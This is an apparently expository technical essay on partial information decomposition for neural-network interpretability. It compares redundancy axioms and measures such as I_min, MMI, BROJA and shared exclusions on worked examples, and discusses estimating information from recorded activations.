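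For a pure feature, the ranges shrink to single points. If I(F;B|A) = 0, then I(F;A,B) = I(F;A), and the upper and lower limits on R both equal I(F;B). This is why the fruit feature had exactly 0.53 bits of redundancy and 0.47 unique bits before any redundancy measure was chosen. The choice of measure can therefore matter only for features that have already failed the purity test. Even for some of those, the ranges are single points, because this also happens when either factor provides no information on its own, as with exclusive-or.

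### How a mixed feature mixes

PID can add a description of these failures. One feature from earlier records two independent bits side by side, and another combines a bit that its two sources share with an exclusive-or of the rest. Both have a share of 50% and identical bounds, but an engineer who wants to remove one factor's influence would treat them very differently, because the first feature has a separate part for each factor, while half the content of the second depends on both sources at once.

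Some distinctions will probably remain impossible to draw. A neuron that fires only when A and B are both present, such as the one for red cars, has a share of 55% if each factor is present on 1% of inputs. Its synergy is between 10% and 55% of the total. These figures are close to those of the neuron that fires for either factor, although most people would call one a sensible concept and the other a jumble. If each factor is present half the time, the figures match exactly, because swapping the labels "present" and "absent" turns "A or B" into "A and B". No decomposition that ignores how we name the values can then distinguish the two neurons.

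Williams and Beer's 2011 paper shows what splitting the conditional information can reveal. Using recordings from a patient with sleep apnea, they measured how much heart rate helped to predict the next value of the breathing signal, given that signal's past. The conditional mutual information was positive, but the part unique to heart rate was consistent with zero. Heart rate helped only in combination with the current state of the breathing, and most when chest volume was low. They used their own formula for redundancy, and a different formula could have divided the same total differently.

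## The disputed axioms of redundancy

Many formulas could split the information about the sleeper's breathing, and the three equations don't determine which one to use. Researchers have therefore tried to agree first on the properties, called axioms, that any formula for redundancy should have. They still disagree about most of these axioms, and some of the most appealing ones contradict each other.

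The axioms compare redundancies with different sources and targets, so we write R(A,B→F) for the redundancy between sources A and B about target F.

### The original three

Williams and Beer asked for three properties, which Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, set out roughly as follows:

Symmetry: R(A,B→F) = R(B,A→F)

Self-redundancy: R(A→F) = I(F;A)

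Monotonicity: R(A,B,C→F) ≤ R(A,B→F), with equality if C includes A or B

We can think of the variables as people. The order in which we name two people doesn't affect what they both know. With only one person, everything they know counts as shared. What three people all know can't exceed what two of them both know, and the two amounts are equal if the third person knows everything that one of the others knows.

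These axioms already restrict R(A,B→F) to between zero and the smaller of I(F;A) and I(F;B). Removing B can't lower redundancy, so R(A,B→F) ≤ R(A→F) = I(F;A), and likewise R(A,B→F) ≤ I(F;B). For the lower limit, suppose we add a third source that is constant, such as a label that is the same for every input. A and B both trivially include a constant, so the redundancy among all three sources equals the information in the constant, which is zero. Adding a source can't raise redundancy, so R(A,B→F) must be at least zero.

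Synergy can still be negative. For example, when the feature records both the type and the colour of fruit, and the two agree 90% of the time, each factor alone provides 1 bit about the feature and together they provide 1.47 bits, so S = 1.47 − 1 − 1 + R = R − 0.53. *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) proposes a formula that satisfies all three axioms and gives zero redundancy in cases like this one, so synergy would be −0.53 bits.

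### Local positivity and re-encoding invariance

Local positivity requires every atom (R, U_A, U_B and S) to be at least zero. For the fruit feature, this means R is at least 0.53. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* why the axiom is appealing: if information measures how strongly variables depend on each other, it is zero when they are independent, and it cannot be lower because no dependence is weaker than that.

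Re-encoding invariance requires the atoms to stay the same when we apply an invertible transformation to the target or any source. For example, multiplying a neuron's activations by ten shouldn't change what the neuron encodes. Matthias and colleagues consider this the least negotiable property, and all 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compared have it.

It also limits what PID can detect. In the earlier example, two neurons each stored one concept until a 45-degree rotation mixed them. If the target is the pair of neurons, the rotation can't change any atom, because rotating back recovers the original activations. To detect the mixing, we have to take one neuron at a time as the target.

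### Do independent factors share anything?

The most disputed example is the two-bit copy, the feature F = (A, B), where A and B are independent fair bits. Local positivity allows any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit. Williams and Beer's own formula gives 1 bit, because A and B provide the same amount of information about each value of F.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected to this result. A reveals one half of F and B reveals the other half, so although the two provide the same amount of information, they don't provide the same information. Harder and colleagues proposed a fourth axiom, the identity property, for any target that is simply a copy of its two sources:

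R(A,B→(A,B)) = I(A;B)

In words, the sources share as much information about the copy as they have about each other. For the fruit feature, this makes redundancy 0.53 bits and synergy zero. Ince later proposed a weaker version, independent identity, which requires only that R(A,B→(A,B)) = 0 if A and B are independent. Kolchinsky finds the weaker version natural but doubts that redundancy has to satisfy the stronger one.

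Opponents reply by relabelling the target's four activations as 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of 00, 01, 10 and 11. Under re-encoding invariance, this can't affect redundancy, but the number 3 doesn't have one part that comes from A and another that comes from B. If both bits are 0, the activation is 1. Someone who sees only A rules out 3 and 4, and someone who sees only B rules out 2 and 4. Both know that the activation isn't 4, so they share some information about F even though A and B are independent.

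The shared-exclusions measure counts knowledge of this kind. Ruling out one of four activations raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Matthias and colleagues, who include the measure's inventors, conclude that the identity property suits some ideas of redundancy but not others. Liardi and colleagues report a similar defence by Finn and Lizier, who argue that independent sources can happen to exclude the same possibilities.

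The relabelling argument doesn't refute the identity property by itself. A formula can use the fact that F and the pair (A,B) determine each other, because this follows from the probabilities alone and doesn't depend on how the activations are named. BROJA, a measure by Bertschinger and colleagues, satisfies both identity and re-encoding invariance when there are two sources. The argument does show that we can't justify zero redundancy by pointing to the two halves of F, since another labelling has no halves.

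Chicharro draws the opposite conclusion and gives up re-encoding invariance to keep independent identity. On this view, which Liardi and colleagues summarise, redundancy depends on what the target is made of, so the meaning of its values matters. That makes sense if, for example, the target is the joint future of two separate processes, where we know which part belongs to which process. It is harder to apply to a neuron, whose activation is a single number. The researcher would have to decide which part of that number is about shape and which is about colour, which is close to what they were using the decomposition to find out.

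### The Blackwell property

Another approach is to ask what the sources are good for. Suppose you have to choose an action whose payoff depends on F, and you can look at either A or B first. If A never gives you a better expected payoff than B, whatever the payoffs are, it seems fair to say that A has no unique information about F. A theorem by Blackwell shows that this happens exactly when A is a "garbling" of B, which means that one can imitate A by taking B and adding noise:

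p(a|f) = Σ_b k(a|b) p(b|f)

Here k(a|b) is the probability of reporting the value a after seeing b, and it must not depend on F. Under the Blackwell property, U_A = 0 if and only if such a k exists.

This determines the redundancy for the adding neuron, F = A + B, which could otherwise be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 bits. If F is 0, both factors are 0. If F is 2, both are 1. If F is 1, each factor on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A and B therefore have the same probabilities given F, so neither is more useful for betting on F. Both unique parts are zero, which makes redundancy 0.5 bits and synergy 1 bit. If each property is present half the time, the same reasoning gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy for the neuron that fires only for red cars.

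In both examples the factors are independent but still carry redundant information about the target. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the way the factors combine to determine the target. It doesn't violate the independent identity axiom, because that axiom applies only when the target is a copy of its two factors, and neither neuron is.

### On or off, and how strongly

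We can often divide a feature's activation into two parts: whether the feature is on, and how strong it is when on. Mutual information allows us to deal with the parts one after the other. If F consists of F₁ and F₂, then

I(F;A) = I(F₁;A) + I(F₂;A|F₁)

*Shared Information* (2012) proposed that redundancy should obey the same rule, now known as the target chain rule:

R(A,B→F) = R(A,B→F₁) + R(A,B→F₂|F₁)

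The last term is the redundancy about F₂ for each value of F₁, averaged over those values.

Suppose a neuron is off when two independent fair bits A and B are equal, fires weakly when only B is 1, and fires strongly when only A is 1. Neither A nor B alone gives any information about whether the neuron is on, so the redundancy about this is zero. Once we know that the neuron is on, either A or B alone determines how strongly it fires, which is one fully redundant bit. The neuron is on half the time, so the chain rule gives R = 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. The Blackwell property gives the same answer, because this is the adding neuron with the values of B swapped and the activations renamed.

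If redundancy is never negative, the chain rule also implies target monotonicity, meaning that adding detail to the target can't reduce redundancy. This seems hard to deny, because if A and B share some information about whether the neuron is on, they should still share it when the target also includes how strongly the neuron is active.

Rauh and colleagues show that BROJA violates target monotonicity, using an example equivalent to the red-car neuron. "Red" and "car" share 0.31 bits about whether the neuron fires. If the target also records the colour and the object separately, it becomes a copy of the two factors, apart from labels, and by independent identity the factors share no information about it. Adding detail to the target has turned the shared information into unique information.

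*On extractable shared information* (2017) describes how to restore monotonicity by raising a redundancy measure just enough that no target has less redundancy than a coarser version of itself. In the example, "red" and "car" would then share at least 0.31 bits about the detailed target, which violates independent identity. The method also can't make redundancy and unique information monotone at the same time.

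### Why the chain rule fails for two factors

Suppose we change the neuron above so that its activation is negative, instead of zero, when A and B are equal. Its sign then shows whether A and B differ, and its size shows the value of A.

| A | B | Sign | Size | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | negative | small | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | positive | small | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | positive | large | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | negative | large | −2 |

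Each combination of A and B produces a different activation, so this case is the two-bit copy with new labels. Matthias and colleagues apply the chain rule to it in both orders.

B provides no information about the size, and redundancy can't exceed what either source provides, so the redundancy about the size is zero. The size determines A, so once we know the size, A adds nothing about the sign. The remaining redundancy is therefore also zero, for a total of 0 bits.

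If we start with the sign instead, the redundancy is again zero, because neither factor alone gives any information about it. But once we know whether A and B differ, each factor determines the other, so each alone determines the size. The size therefore adds one fully redundant bit, for a total of 1 bit.

The two calculations use the same feature and factors and differ only in the order of the parts, which can't matter under re-encoding invariance. Hence no measure can satisfy local positivity, the target chain rule and re-encoding invariance together. Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related theorem, that the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's three original axioms if the order of the parts makes no difference. They attribute the conflict to the way learning part of the target can change how the sources relate to each other. Here, learning the sign turned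 two independent factors into copies.

Any two of Matthias and colleagues' three properties can hold together. They constructed a decomposition that satisfies local positivity and the chain rule, but its atoms depend on the order of the parts. For the feature in the table, it gives one unique bit from each factor if the size comes first, and one redundant bit and one synergistic bit if the sign comes first.

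### A further conflict with three factors

The theorem by Rauh and colleagues uses the same four-valued feature, F, but adds a third factor, C, which is the exclusive-or of A and B. Any two of the three factors are independent, and together they determine the third and hence F. F is therefore a relabelled copy of each pair of factors. Independent identity and re-encoding invariance then imply that no two factors share any information about F.

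But each factor alone provides 1 bit about F, and all three together provide only 2. Three bits fit into two only if they overlap, so if no atom is negative, at least one pair of factors must share information about F. This contradicts the previous result. In the original proof, one atom is −1 bit or lower.

Rauh and colleagues assumed Williams and Beer's axioms together with local positivity and the full identity property, and they used re-encoding invariance without listing it. Matthias and colleagues show that independent identity is enough in place of full identity, and that the proof doesn't need the inequality in the monotonicity axiom. They also show that the properties conflict whenever there are three or more sources. With two sources there is no conflict, because BROJA satisfies them all.

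| Properties that can't all hold | Fewest sources |
|---|---|
| Chain rule, local positivity, re-encoding invariance | 2 |
| Chain rule, the three original axioms | 2 |
| Non-negative redundancy, independent identity, target monotonicity, mechanistic redundancy | 2 |
| Local positivity, independent identity, re-encoding invariance | 3 |

A researcher who compares one feature with two factors can therefore ignore the last row. Even with three or more factors, the theorem rules out only a formula that works for every distribution. Matthias and colleagues note that a measure might still satisfy all the properties for some restricted class of distributions, and few people would list a factor that is the exclusive-or of two others.

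Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to work out, from the known theorems, which of 20 proposed properties could hold together. For two sources, and with the three original axioms kept, the prover found that only the chain rule had to be dropped. But at least one more has to be dropped, because the red-car neuron shows that four of the remaining 19 conflict for two sources: the Blackwell property, independent identity, target monotonicity and re-encoding invariance. Liardi and colleagues suspected that some conflicts were still undiscovered, because no existing measure satisfies all 19.

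### What to give up

Most researchers give up the chain rule. Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compared, 17 violate it. We can't use these measures to decompose a feature in stages, because the redundancy about whether a neuron is on, plus the redundancy about its strength once it is on, needn't equal the redundancy about its full activation. Anyone using such a measure should choose one of these targets beforehand and not combine results from several.

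Others accept negative atoms and interpret them as misinformation. Matthias and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive-or. Suppose A and B are both 0, so F is 0. Someone who sees A and someone who sees B both know that at least one of the bits is 0. This leaves three equally likely combinations, and F is 0 in only one. Their shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true value from 1/2 to 1/3, so shared exclusions gives a redundancy of log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Seeing A itself brings the probability back to 1/2, and this recovery counts as positive unique information.

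The interpretation is coherent, but accepting negative atoms isn't enough to keep the chain rule. The proof above needs only two very weak assumptions about redundancy. The first is that a source with no information about the target shares none with another source, and the second is that two sources which each determine the target share all the information about it. A measure that satisfies the chain rule and re-encoding invariance has to violate one of these assumptions, and both measures that satisfy those properties violate the first.

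Without local positivity, the decomposition can mislead us about whether a feature encodes one variable. Suppose F is a copy of A, and B is independent of A, so F is perfectly pure. Finn and Lizier's measure, which satisfies the chain rule, assigns A and B one bit of redundancy about F. The three equations then give A no unique information, B −1 bit of unique information, and 1 bit of synergy. B's unique information and the synergy sum to I(F;B|A) = 0, so the conditional test is still correct, but the synergy alone would suggest that F combines A and B. With local positivity, the only possible decomposition is one bit of unique information from A.

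With three or more factors, dropping the chain rule no longer resolves every conflict. One option is to give up independent identity and keep local positivity. *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Mages et al., 2024) does this with a measure that applies Blackwell's comparison separately to each value of the target. According to Liardi and colleagues' comparison, the measure also satisfies the Blackwell property and works for any number of sources. Without independent identity, however, independent factors can share information about a copy of themselves.

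*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2022) drops the requirement that the atoms add up to the joint information. Given the sizes of two sets, the size of their overlap determines the size of their union, and PID normally assumes that information works the same way. Kolchinsky instead defines redundancy and union information separately. Redundancy is the most information about F in any variable that is less informative than every source. Union information is the least information about F in any variable that is more informative than every source. Unique information is still I(F;A) minus redundancy, but synergy is now the joint information minus the union information.

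None of these quantities is negative, but they may not sum to the total. For the fruit feature, if "less informative" means "a garbling of", redundancy and synergy are both zero, while type and colour each have 1 bit of unique information. These sum to 2 bits, but the two factors together provide only 1.47 bits. Matthias and colleagues object that the parts then can't all be correctly named, since information unique to type shouldn't overlap with information unique to colour.

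The three equations use the same U_B whether we learn B first or after A. In *On the Structure of Information*, Gottwald and Braun (2024) allow two different values, so they can keep every term non-negative and still have the terms add up to the total. They define redundancy as what an observer would learn about the target from either source, in the strict sense of common knowledge, and the two-bit copy has none. The drawback is that the unique parts depend on the order in which we learn the factors. For the adding neuron, their definitions give no redundancy and no synergy. The factor we learn first provides half a bit, and the other then provides a full bit.

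## Rival redundancy measures tried on the same simple features

Researchers disagree about both the axioms and the formula for redundancy, and have proposed at least 19 approaches so far. Four of them are enough to show how much the answers can differ. I_min is the original formula, MMI is the simplest, BROJA comes from decision theory, and shared exclusions allows negative atoms. When A and B are bits, we can work out all four by hand and see how well each describes a feature we already understand.

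### Two measures that take a minimum

A and B can provide the same average amount of information about F while informing us about different values of F. Williams and Beer therefore start with the information that a factor provides about one particular value f:

I(F=f;A) = Σ_a p(a|f) log₂( p(f|a) / p(f) )

This is how much less surprising f becomes, on average, to somebody who learns A. I_min takes the smaller of the amounts from A and B for each value of F, and then averages over the values:

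R = Σ_f p(f) min[ I(F=f;A), I(F=f;B) ]

For the adding neuron, F = A + B, the value 0 has probability 1/4. It occurs only when A is 0, and learning that A is 0 raises its probability to 1/2, so A provides 1 bit about it. A also provides 1 bit about the value 2, by the same reasoning. The value 1 has probability 1/2 whatever A is, so A provides no information about it. B provides the same amounts as A, so the redundancy is R = ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

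The main criticism of I_min is that it assigns a full bit of redundancy to the two independent factors in the two-bit copy, F = (A, B). *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) contrasts this with the more intuitive view that each factor contributes one unique bit.

The relabelling argument gives I_min some support here, but each factor also rules out a value that the other leaves open, so counting all the information as shared seems excessive. A better defence of I_min is that its atoms are never negative for any number of factors.

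MMI, short for minimum mutual information, skips the separate values of F:

R = min[ I(F;A), I(F;B) ]

The motive for using this minimum comes from Gaussian variables, which jointly follow a normal distribution. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) considers decompositions in which redundancy depends only on how F relates to A and how F relates to B. If F is a single Gaussian number, they all give this minimum as the redundancy.

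Outside that setting, MMI is hard to justify as a description of content. The factor that provides less information always gets zero unique information, and if the two provide equal amounts, both get zero. Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, class both I_min and MMI as measures of how much information there is, not what it is about. They acknowledge that such measures are easy to compute even with many variables. MMI is also the largest redundancy that Williams and Beer's axioms allow, so it is a useful upper bound even for people who reject it as a definition of redundancy.

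### Unique information as an advantage in betting

BROJA is named after the initials of its five inventors, Bertschinger and colleagues. They define unique information first and derive redundancy from it, starting from the betting idea behind the Blackwell property. Whether some bet on F favours someone who sees A over someone who sees B depends only on how F relates to A and to B, not on how A and B relate to each other.

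So Bertschinger and colleagues consider every joint distribution Q that keeps the F–A pair and the F–B pair exactly as they are in the data, and leaves the rest free. They then define

U_A = min over Q of I_Q(F;A|B).

I(F;A|B) is the sum of A's unique information and the synergy. The search minimizes the synergy over Q and counts the remaining I(F;A|B) as A's unique information.

For the two-bit copy, F determines both A and B, so the two pairs fix the whole distribution and only one Q is possible. U_A is then I(F;A|B) = 1 bit, and U_B is also 1 bit. For exclusive-or, each pair is distributed like two independent coin flips, so Q can make all three variables independent. This gives U_A = 0 and leaves one bit of synergy. For "A and B", F relates to A exactly as it relates to B, so Q can make A and B identical. B then provides all the information about F that A does, so U_A is again zero.

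In that last example A and B are independent in the data, but the calculation turns them into copies of each other. Liardi and colleagues report the complaint that this inflates the correlation between sources and so overestimates redundancy. For example, suppose we change the adding neuron so that A and B really are copies of one fair bit, while F is still 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. F is 0 only if the bit is 0 and 2 only if the bit is 1, but it can be 1 with either. F then has the same joint distribution with each factor as in the original neuron, so BROJA gives both neurons 0.5 bits of redundancy, even though the factors are independent in the original and identical in the variant.

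Bertschinger and colleagues can answer that BROJA registers the difference as synergy, since the original neuron has one bit of it and the variant has none. They think anything that depends on all three variables together should count as synergy. They also prove that, of all continuous, non-negative measures that use only the two pairs, BROJA gives the smallest redundancy and synergy. So I_min and MMI must give a feature at least as much synergy as BROJA does.

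I find BROJA harder to defend on a different example. Suppose each video in a dataset has either a caption or a soundtrack, never both, and whichever it has names the animal on screen, a cat or a dog. Let F be the animal, and let A and B be what the caption and soundtrack name (cat, dog or none). Only one source identifies the animal in any given video, yet BROJA assigns no unique information to either, because F relates to A and B in the same way. It instead assigns half a bit each to redundancy and synergy. Shared exclusions assigns half a bit of unique information to each source, and no redundancy or synergy.

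*Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement* (2018) examines a distribution of this kind and calls BROJA's view the "elephant", after the parable in which blind men each feel part of the same animal. In this view, the sources are partial observations of the target. In the opposing "camel" view, as Liardi and colleagues explain, the sources together build the target. A network computes its features from an input that contains the factors, so the camel view seems closer to what an interpretability researcher has in mind, which counts somewhat against BROJA.

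BROJA also works for only two sources, but this is less restrictive than it sounds because B can stand for all the other factors together, as in the conditional test. BROJA has 16 of the 20 properties that Liardi and colleagues checked, more than any other measure.

### What both factors rule out

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, wanted a measure that draws only on information theory and never takes a minimum or maximum. These operations generally make a formula non-differentiable at some points, which is a drawback for training a network on it.

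Suppose that A = a and B = b on some input. Anybody who knows A can confirm the statement "A is a or B is b", and so can anybody who knows B. Makkeh and colleagues argue that this statement contains exactly what the two have in common. Shared exclusions measures how much it changes the probability of F's true value, and averages over inputs:

R = Σ p(a,b,f) log₂( P(f | A=a or B=b) / P(f) )

The statement always leaves three of the four combinations of two fair bits. The calculation for "A and B" is as follows.

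| A | B | F | Probability of F's value beforehand | Probability after the statement | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 | −0.170 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 | −0.170 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.415 |

The average gain is 0.123 bits, compared with 0.311 for the other three measures. In the two middle rows, the shared statement is misleading because it lowers the probability of the true value of F.

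The atoms can be negative, which is the obvious objection. Makkeh and colleagues read negative values as misinformation, and show that every atom splits into an informative part and a misinformative part, neither of which is ever negative. The person receiving the statement must not know that both halves are true, because they could then work out A and B exactly and would have far more than the shared information.

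Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, chose shared exclusions to study the layers of image classifiers because the measure relies only on notions from probability theory, whereas other measures bring in decision theory or gambling. That is a fair reason to prefer the definition, but it doesn't guarantee that the atoms will mean what we want them to.

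### Five features under four measures

In the table, A and B are independent fair bits, F is always the target, and all entries are in bits. The redundancy and the mutual informations together determine the unique parts and the synergy.

| Feature F | Measure | R | U_A | U_B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I_min, MMI, BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | −0.415 | 0.415 |
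| (A, B) | I_min, MMI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (A, B) | BROJA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (A, B) | Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| A and B | I_min, MMI, BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| A xor B | I_min, MMI, BROJA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A xor B | Shared exclusions | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| A + B | I_min, MMI, BROJA | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
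| A + B | Shared exclusions | −0.085 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

The three non-negative measures disagree about only one of these features, the two-bit copy. Shared exclusions disagrees with them about all five.

### Pure features and negative atoms

I_min, MMI and BROJA all describe the pure feature, F = A, correctly, because local positivity forces U_B and S to be zero when I(F;B|A) is zero. For the four mixed features, each measure makes U_B or S positive. Any of the three therefore separates pure features from mixed ones, but this only repeats the result of the conditional test.

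Under the shared-exclusions measure, the individual atoms don't separate these features. The pure feature, the two-bit copy, exclusive-or and the adding neuron all have 0.415 bits of synergy. Ranking features by this synergy would therefore place a neuron that ignores B level with one that is uninformative without it.

The case where A and B are both 1, and so F is 1, shows where B's −0.415 comes from. The statement "A is 1 or B is 1" leaves three combinations, and F is 1 in two of them, so the probability of the true value rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who sees that B is 1 knows this statement is true, but can also rule out the combination in which A is 1 and B is 0. The probability therefore falls back to 1/2, and the measure counts this fall as negative unique information. U_B and S still add up to zero, as they must for a pure feature.

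Splitting each atom into informative and misinformative parts explains why B's unique information is negative, since it is 0.585 informative bits minus 1 misinformative bit. But the synergy is 0.415 informative bits and no misinformative bits, so the pure feature still seems to combine A and B.

The problem gets worse if the irrelevant factor has more values. If B has k equally likely values and is still independent of A, the shared statement raises the probability of F's true value from 1/2 to k/(k + 1), so the redundancy is log₂(2k/(k + 1)). With ten values, the redundancy and the synergy are both 0.86 bits. A pure colour feature would therefore look mostly synergistic when compared with a detailed list of shapes, even though it ignores shape.

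Because atoms can be negative, they also can't be treated as percentages of the total information. For exclusive-or, the two unique atoms under the shared-exclusions measure add up to 1.17 bits, or 117% of the total. Anyone who uses the measure should therefore report all four atoms with their signs and judge purity by the sum U_B + S.

### Which measures tell kinds of mixing apart

Two of the earlier features had identical mutual informations. One records two independent bits. For the other, A is (C, X) and B is (C, Y), and the feature records the shared bit C and the exclusive-or of X and Y.

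MMI can't distinguish the two features because it uses only the three mutual informations. I_min can't either, and gives both features one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Shared exclusions also gives the two features identical atoms. For the second feature, the shared statement fixes C and leaves three combinations of X and Y, only one of which has the right exclusive-or. The probability of F's value therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/3, as it does for the two-bit copy.

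BROJA is the only one of the four measures that gives the natural reading of both features. It assigns the side-by-side feature one unique bit from each factor, and the other feature one redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

I_min and MMI agree on all five features in the table, but all four measures disagree on Williams and Beer's example from earlier, where F takes a different value in each of three equally likely situations (only A present, only B present, neither present).

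| Measure | R | U_A | U_B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| I_min | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.390 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.138 |
| BROJA | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

Gomes and Figueiredo use the same distribution to criticize a fifth measure, which combines Kolchinsky's redundancy with synergy computed in the usual way. This measure gives zero redundancy and −0.251 bits of synergy. They point out that the distribution is the two-bit copy with one of its four outcomes removed, and that removing an outcome shouldn't create a new type of information. BROJA does quite well by that standard. It leaves synergy at zero and adds some redundancy, which reflects that A and B are now mutually exclusive.

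Even BROJA gives "A or B" and "A and B" the same decomposition when each factor is present half the time, because it is invariant to re-encoding the variables.

### Synergy in a feature that only adds

The adding neuron gives reason to doubt that synergy indicates joint coding, in which the network combines A and B into something new, as with exclusive-or. The neuron only adds A and B, but it has one bit of synergy under three of the measures.

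With the weight on B doubled, F = A + 2B takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each combination of the factors, so it is the two-bit copy with new labels. Under BROJA, synergy falls from one bit to zero and each factor has one unique bit. The feature is still linear, but A = 1 alone and B = 1 alone no longer produce the same value.

Bertschinger and colleagues studied a larger version with two dice, F = A + αB. If the dice are independent and α is 1, BROJA assigns no unique information to either die and about 2.58 bits to synergy. If α is 6, every pair of rolls gives a different total, so each die has 2.58 bits of unique information and the synergy is zero. In these examples, synergy measures how much the two dice's contributions obscure each other in the total.

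Activations are usually continuous, so it is worth doing the same with Gaussian variables. Let A and B be independent with variance 1, and let

F = A + 0.5B + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.25. The variance of F is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Knowing A leaves a variance of 0.5, knowing B leaves 1.25, and knowing both leaves 0.25. For Gaussian variables, mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio by which the variance shrinks:

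I(F;A) = ½ log₂(1.5/0.5) = 0.79 bits

I(F;B) = ½ log₂(1.5/1.25) = 0.13 bits

I(F;A,B) = ½ log₂(1.5/0.25) = 1.29 bits

MMI sets the redundancy to 0.13 bits. A then has 0.66 bits of unique information, B has none, and the synergy is 1.29 − 0.79 = 0.5 bits. So 39% of the information in this noisy weighted sum is synergistic. I_min and BROJA give the same result, since Liardi and colleagues note that both agree with MMI whenever two Gaussian sources have a single Gaussian variable as their target.

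The synergy arises because variation in A obscures B's contribution. B accounts for 0.25 of a total variance of 1.5, but if we know A, we can subtract it, and B then accounts for 0.25 of the remaining 0.5. This makes B much more informative once A is known. Less noise strengthens the effect. Reducing the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.01, with the same weights, raises the synergy to 2.35 bits, or 67% of the total. Synergy therefore doesn't imply a nonlinear combination, and in a nearly noiseless network even a plain sum can be mostly synergistic.

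U_B = 0 means that A is at least as good as B for any bet on F, because halving A and adding independent noise of variance 0.75 gives a variable that relates to F exactly as B does. F still depends on B, which has a weight of 0.5 and contributes half a bit once we know A. An engineer who wanted to remove B's influence would therefore be wrong to treat U_B = 0 as a reason to leave this feature alone.

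When the target is a single Gaussian number, at least one of the factors always has zero unique information. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) gives a formula for this case, based on the ratio of the target's variance once B is known to its variance once A is known. Only A has unique information if the ratio is above 1, and only B does if it is below 1. Here the ratio is 1.25/0.5 = 2.5, so A has ½ log₂ 2.5 = 0.66 bits of unique information.

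A target with several dimensions has several such ratios, and both factors can then have unique information. If one neuron is A plus noise of variance 0.25 and another is B plus independent noise of the same variance, BROJA gives each factor 1.16 bits of unique information about the pair of neurons, with no redundancy or synergy. MMI divides the same information into 1.16 bits of redundancy and 1.16 bits of synergy.

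For a single neuron, BROJA and MMI coincide in the Gaussian case, and MMI's atoms only rearrange the three mutual informations. If a neuron's activation and its factors are close to jointly Gaussian, a researcher who has already measured I(F;A), I(F;B) and I(F;A,B) will learn nothing more from either decomposition. A researcher can learn more from BROJA when the variables are discrete or far from Gaussian, but the joint distribution is also harder to estimate in those cases.

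## Estimating the parts from recorded activations

The examples so far used exact probabilities. For a real network, a researcher has only a list of inputs, each with its labels and the activation it produced, and has to estimate the information from that list. In many networks, the mutual information isn't a useful number even with unlimited data, so problems can arise before any decomposition.

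### Infinite information in a deterministic network

A trained network usually gives the same activation for the same input, and real-valued activations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose A and B are independent fair bits that together determine the input, and let F = A + 0.001B. F has a different value for each combination of A and B (0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001), so it is the two-bit copy with new labels. B's share of the information is 50%, the same as if F encoded both bits equally strongly, even though B's effect on F is a thousandth of A's.

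If the factor is continuous, the information can be infinite. Let A be normally distributed with variance 1, and let F be A plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then I(F;A) is 6.64 bits. Each tenfold reduction in the noise's standard deviation adds 3.3 bits, without limit.

Whole layers have the same problem. Ehrlich and colleagues explain that a network almost always maps different inputs to different activations. A layer's information about the input is therefore infinite if the inputs are continuous, and otherwise equals the entropy of the inputs, whatever the network has learned. In an influential 2017 study, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got finite, changing values by sorting the activations into bins after recording them. Later work showed that these values weren't estimates of the network's mutual information, though they may measure how tightly the activations cluster. In our example,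 bins of width 0.1 make F a pure copy of A, while bins of width 0.0005 make it an even mixture of A and B in the same network.

Photographs and text are less extreme because the labels don't determine the input. Two pictures of red squares produce different activations, and this variation acts like noise. Simple counting still fails, though, because if all 1,000 recorded activations differ, each one identifies its input and therefore its labels. The estimate of I(F;A,B) then equals the full entropy of the labels for every feature, including a random one.

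One remedy is to add random noise to the activations while the network runs, as Goldfeld and colleagues did in 2019. In our example, B adds only about 0.002 bits to what A provides when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but almost the whole bit when it is 0.0001. Choosing the noise level therefore means deciding how small an effect should count. Noise that reaches the later layers limits the information they can use, but if the researcher adds it only to the recording, the result describes a hypothetical observer who sees the noisy activations.

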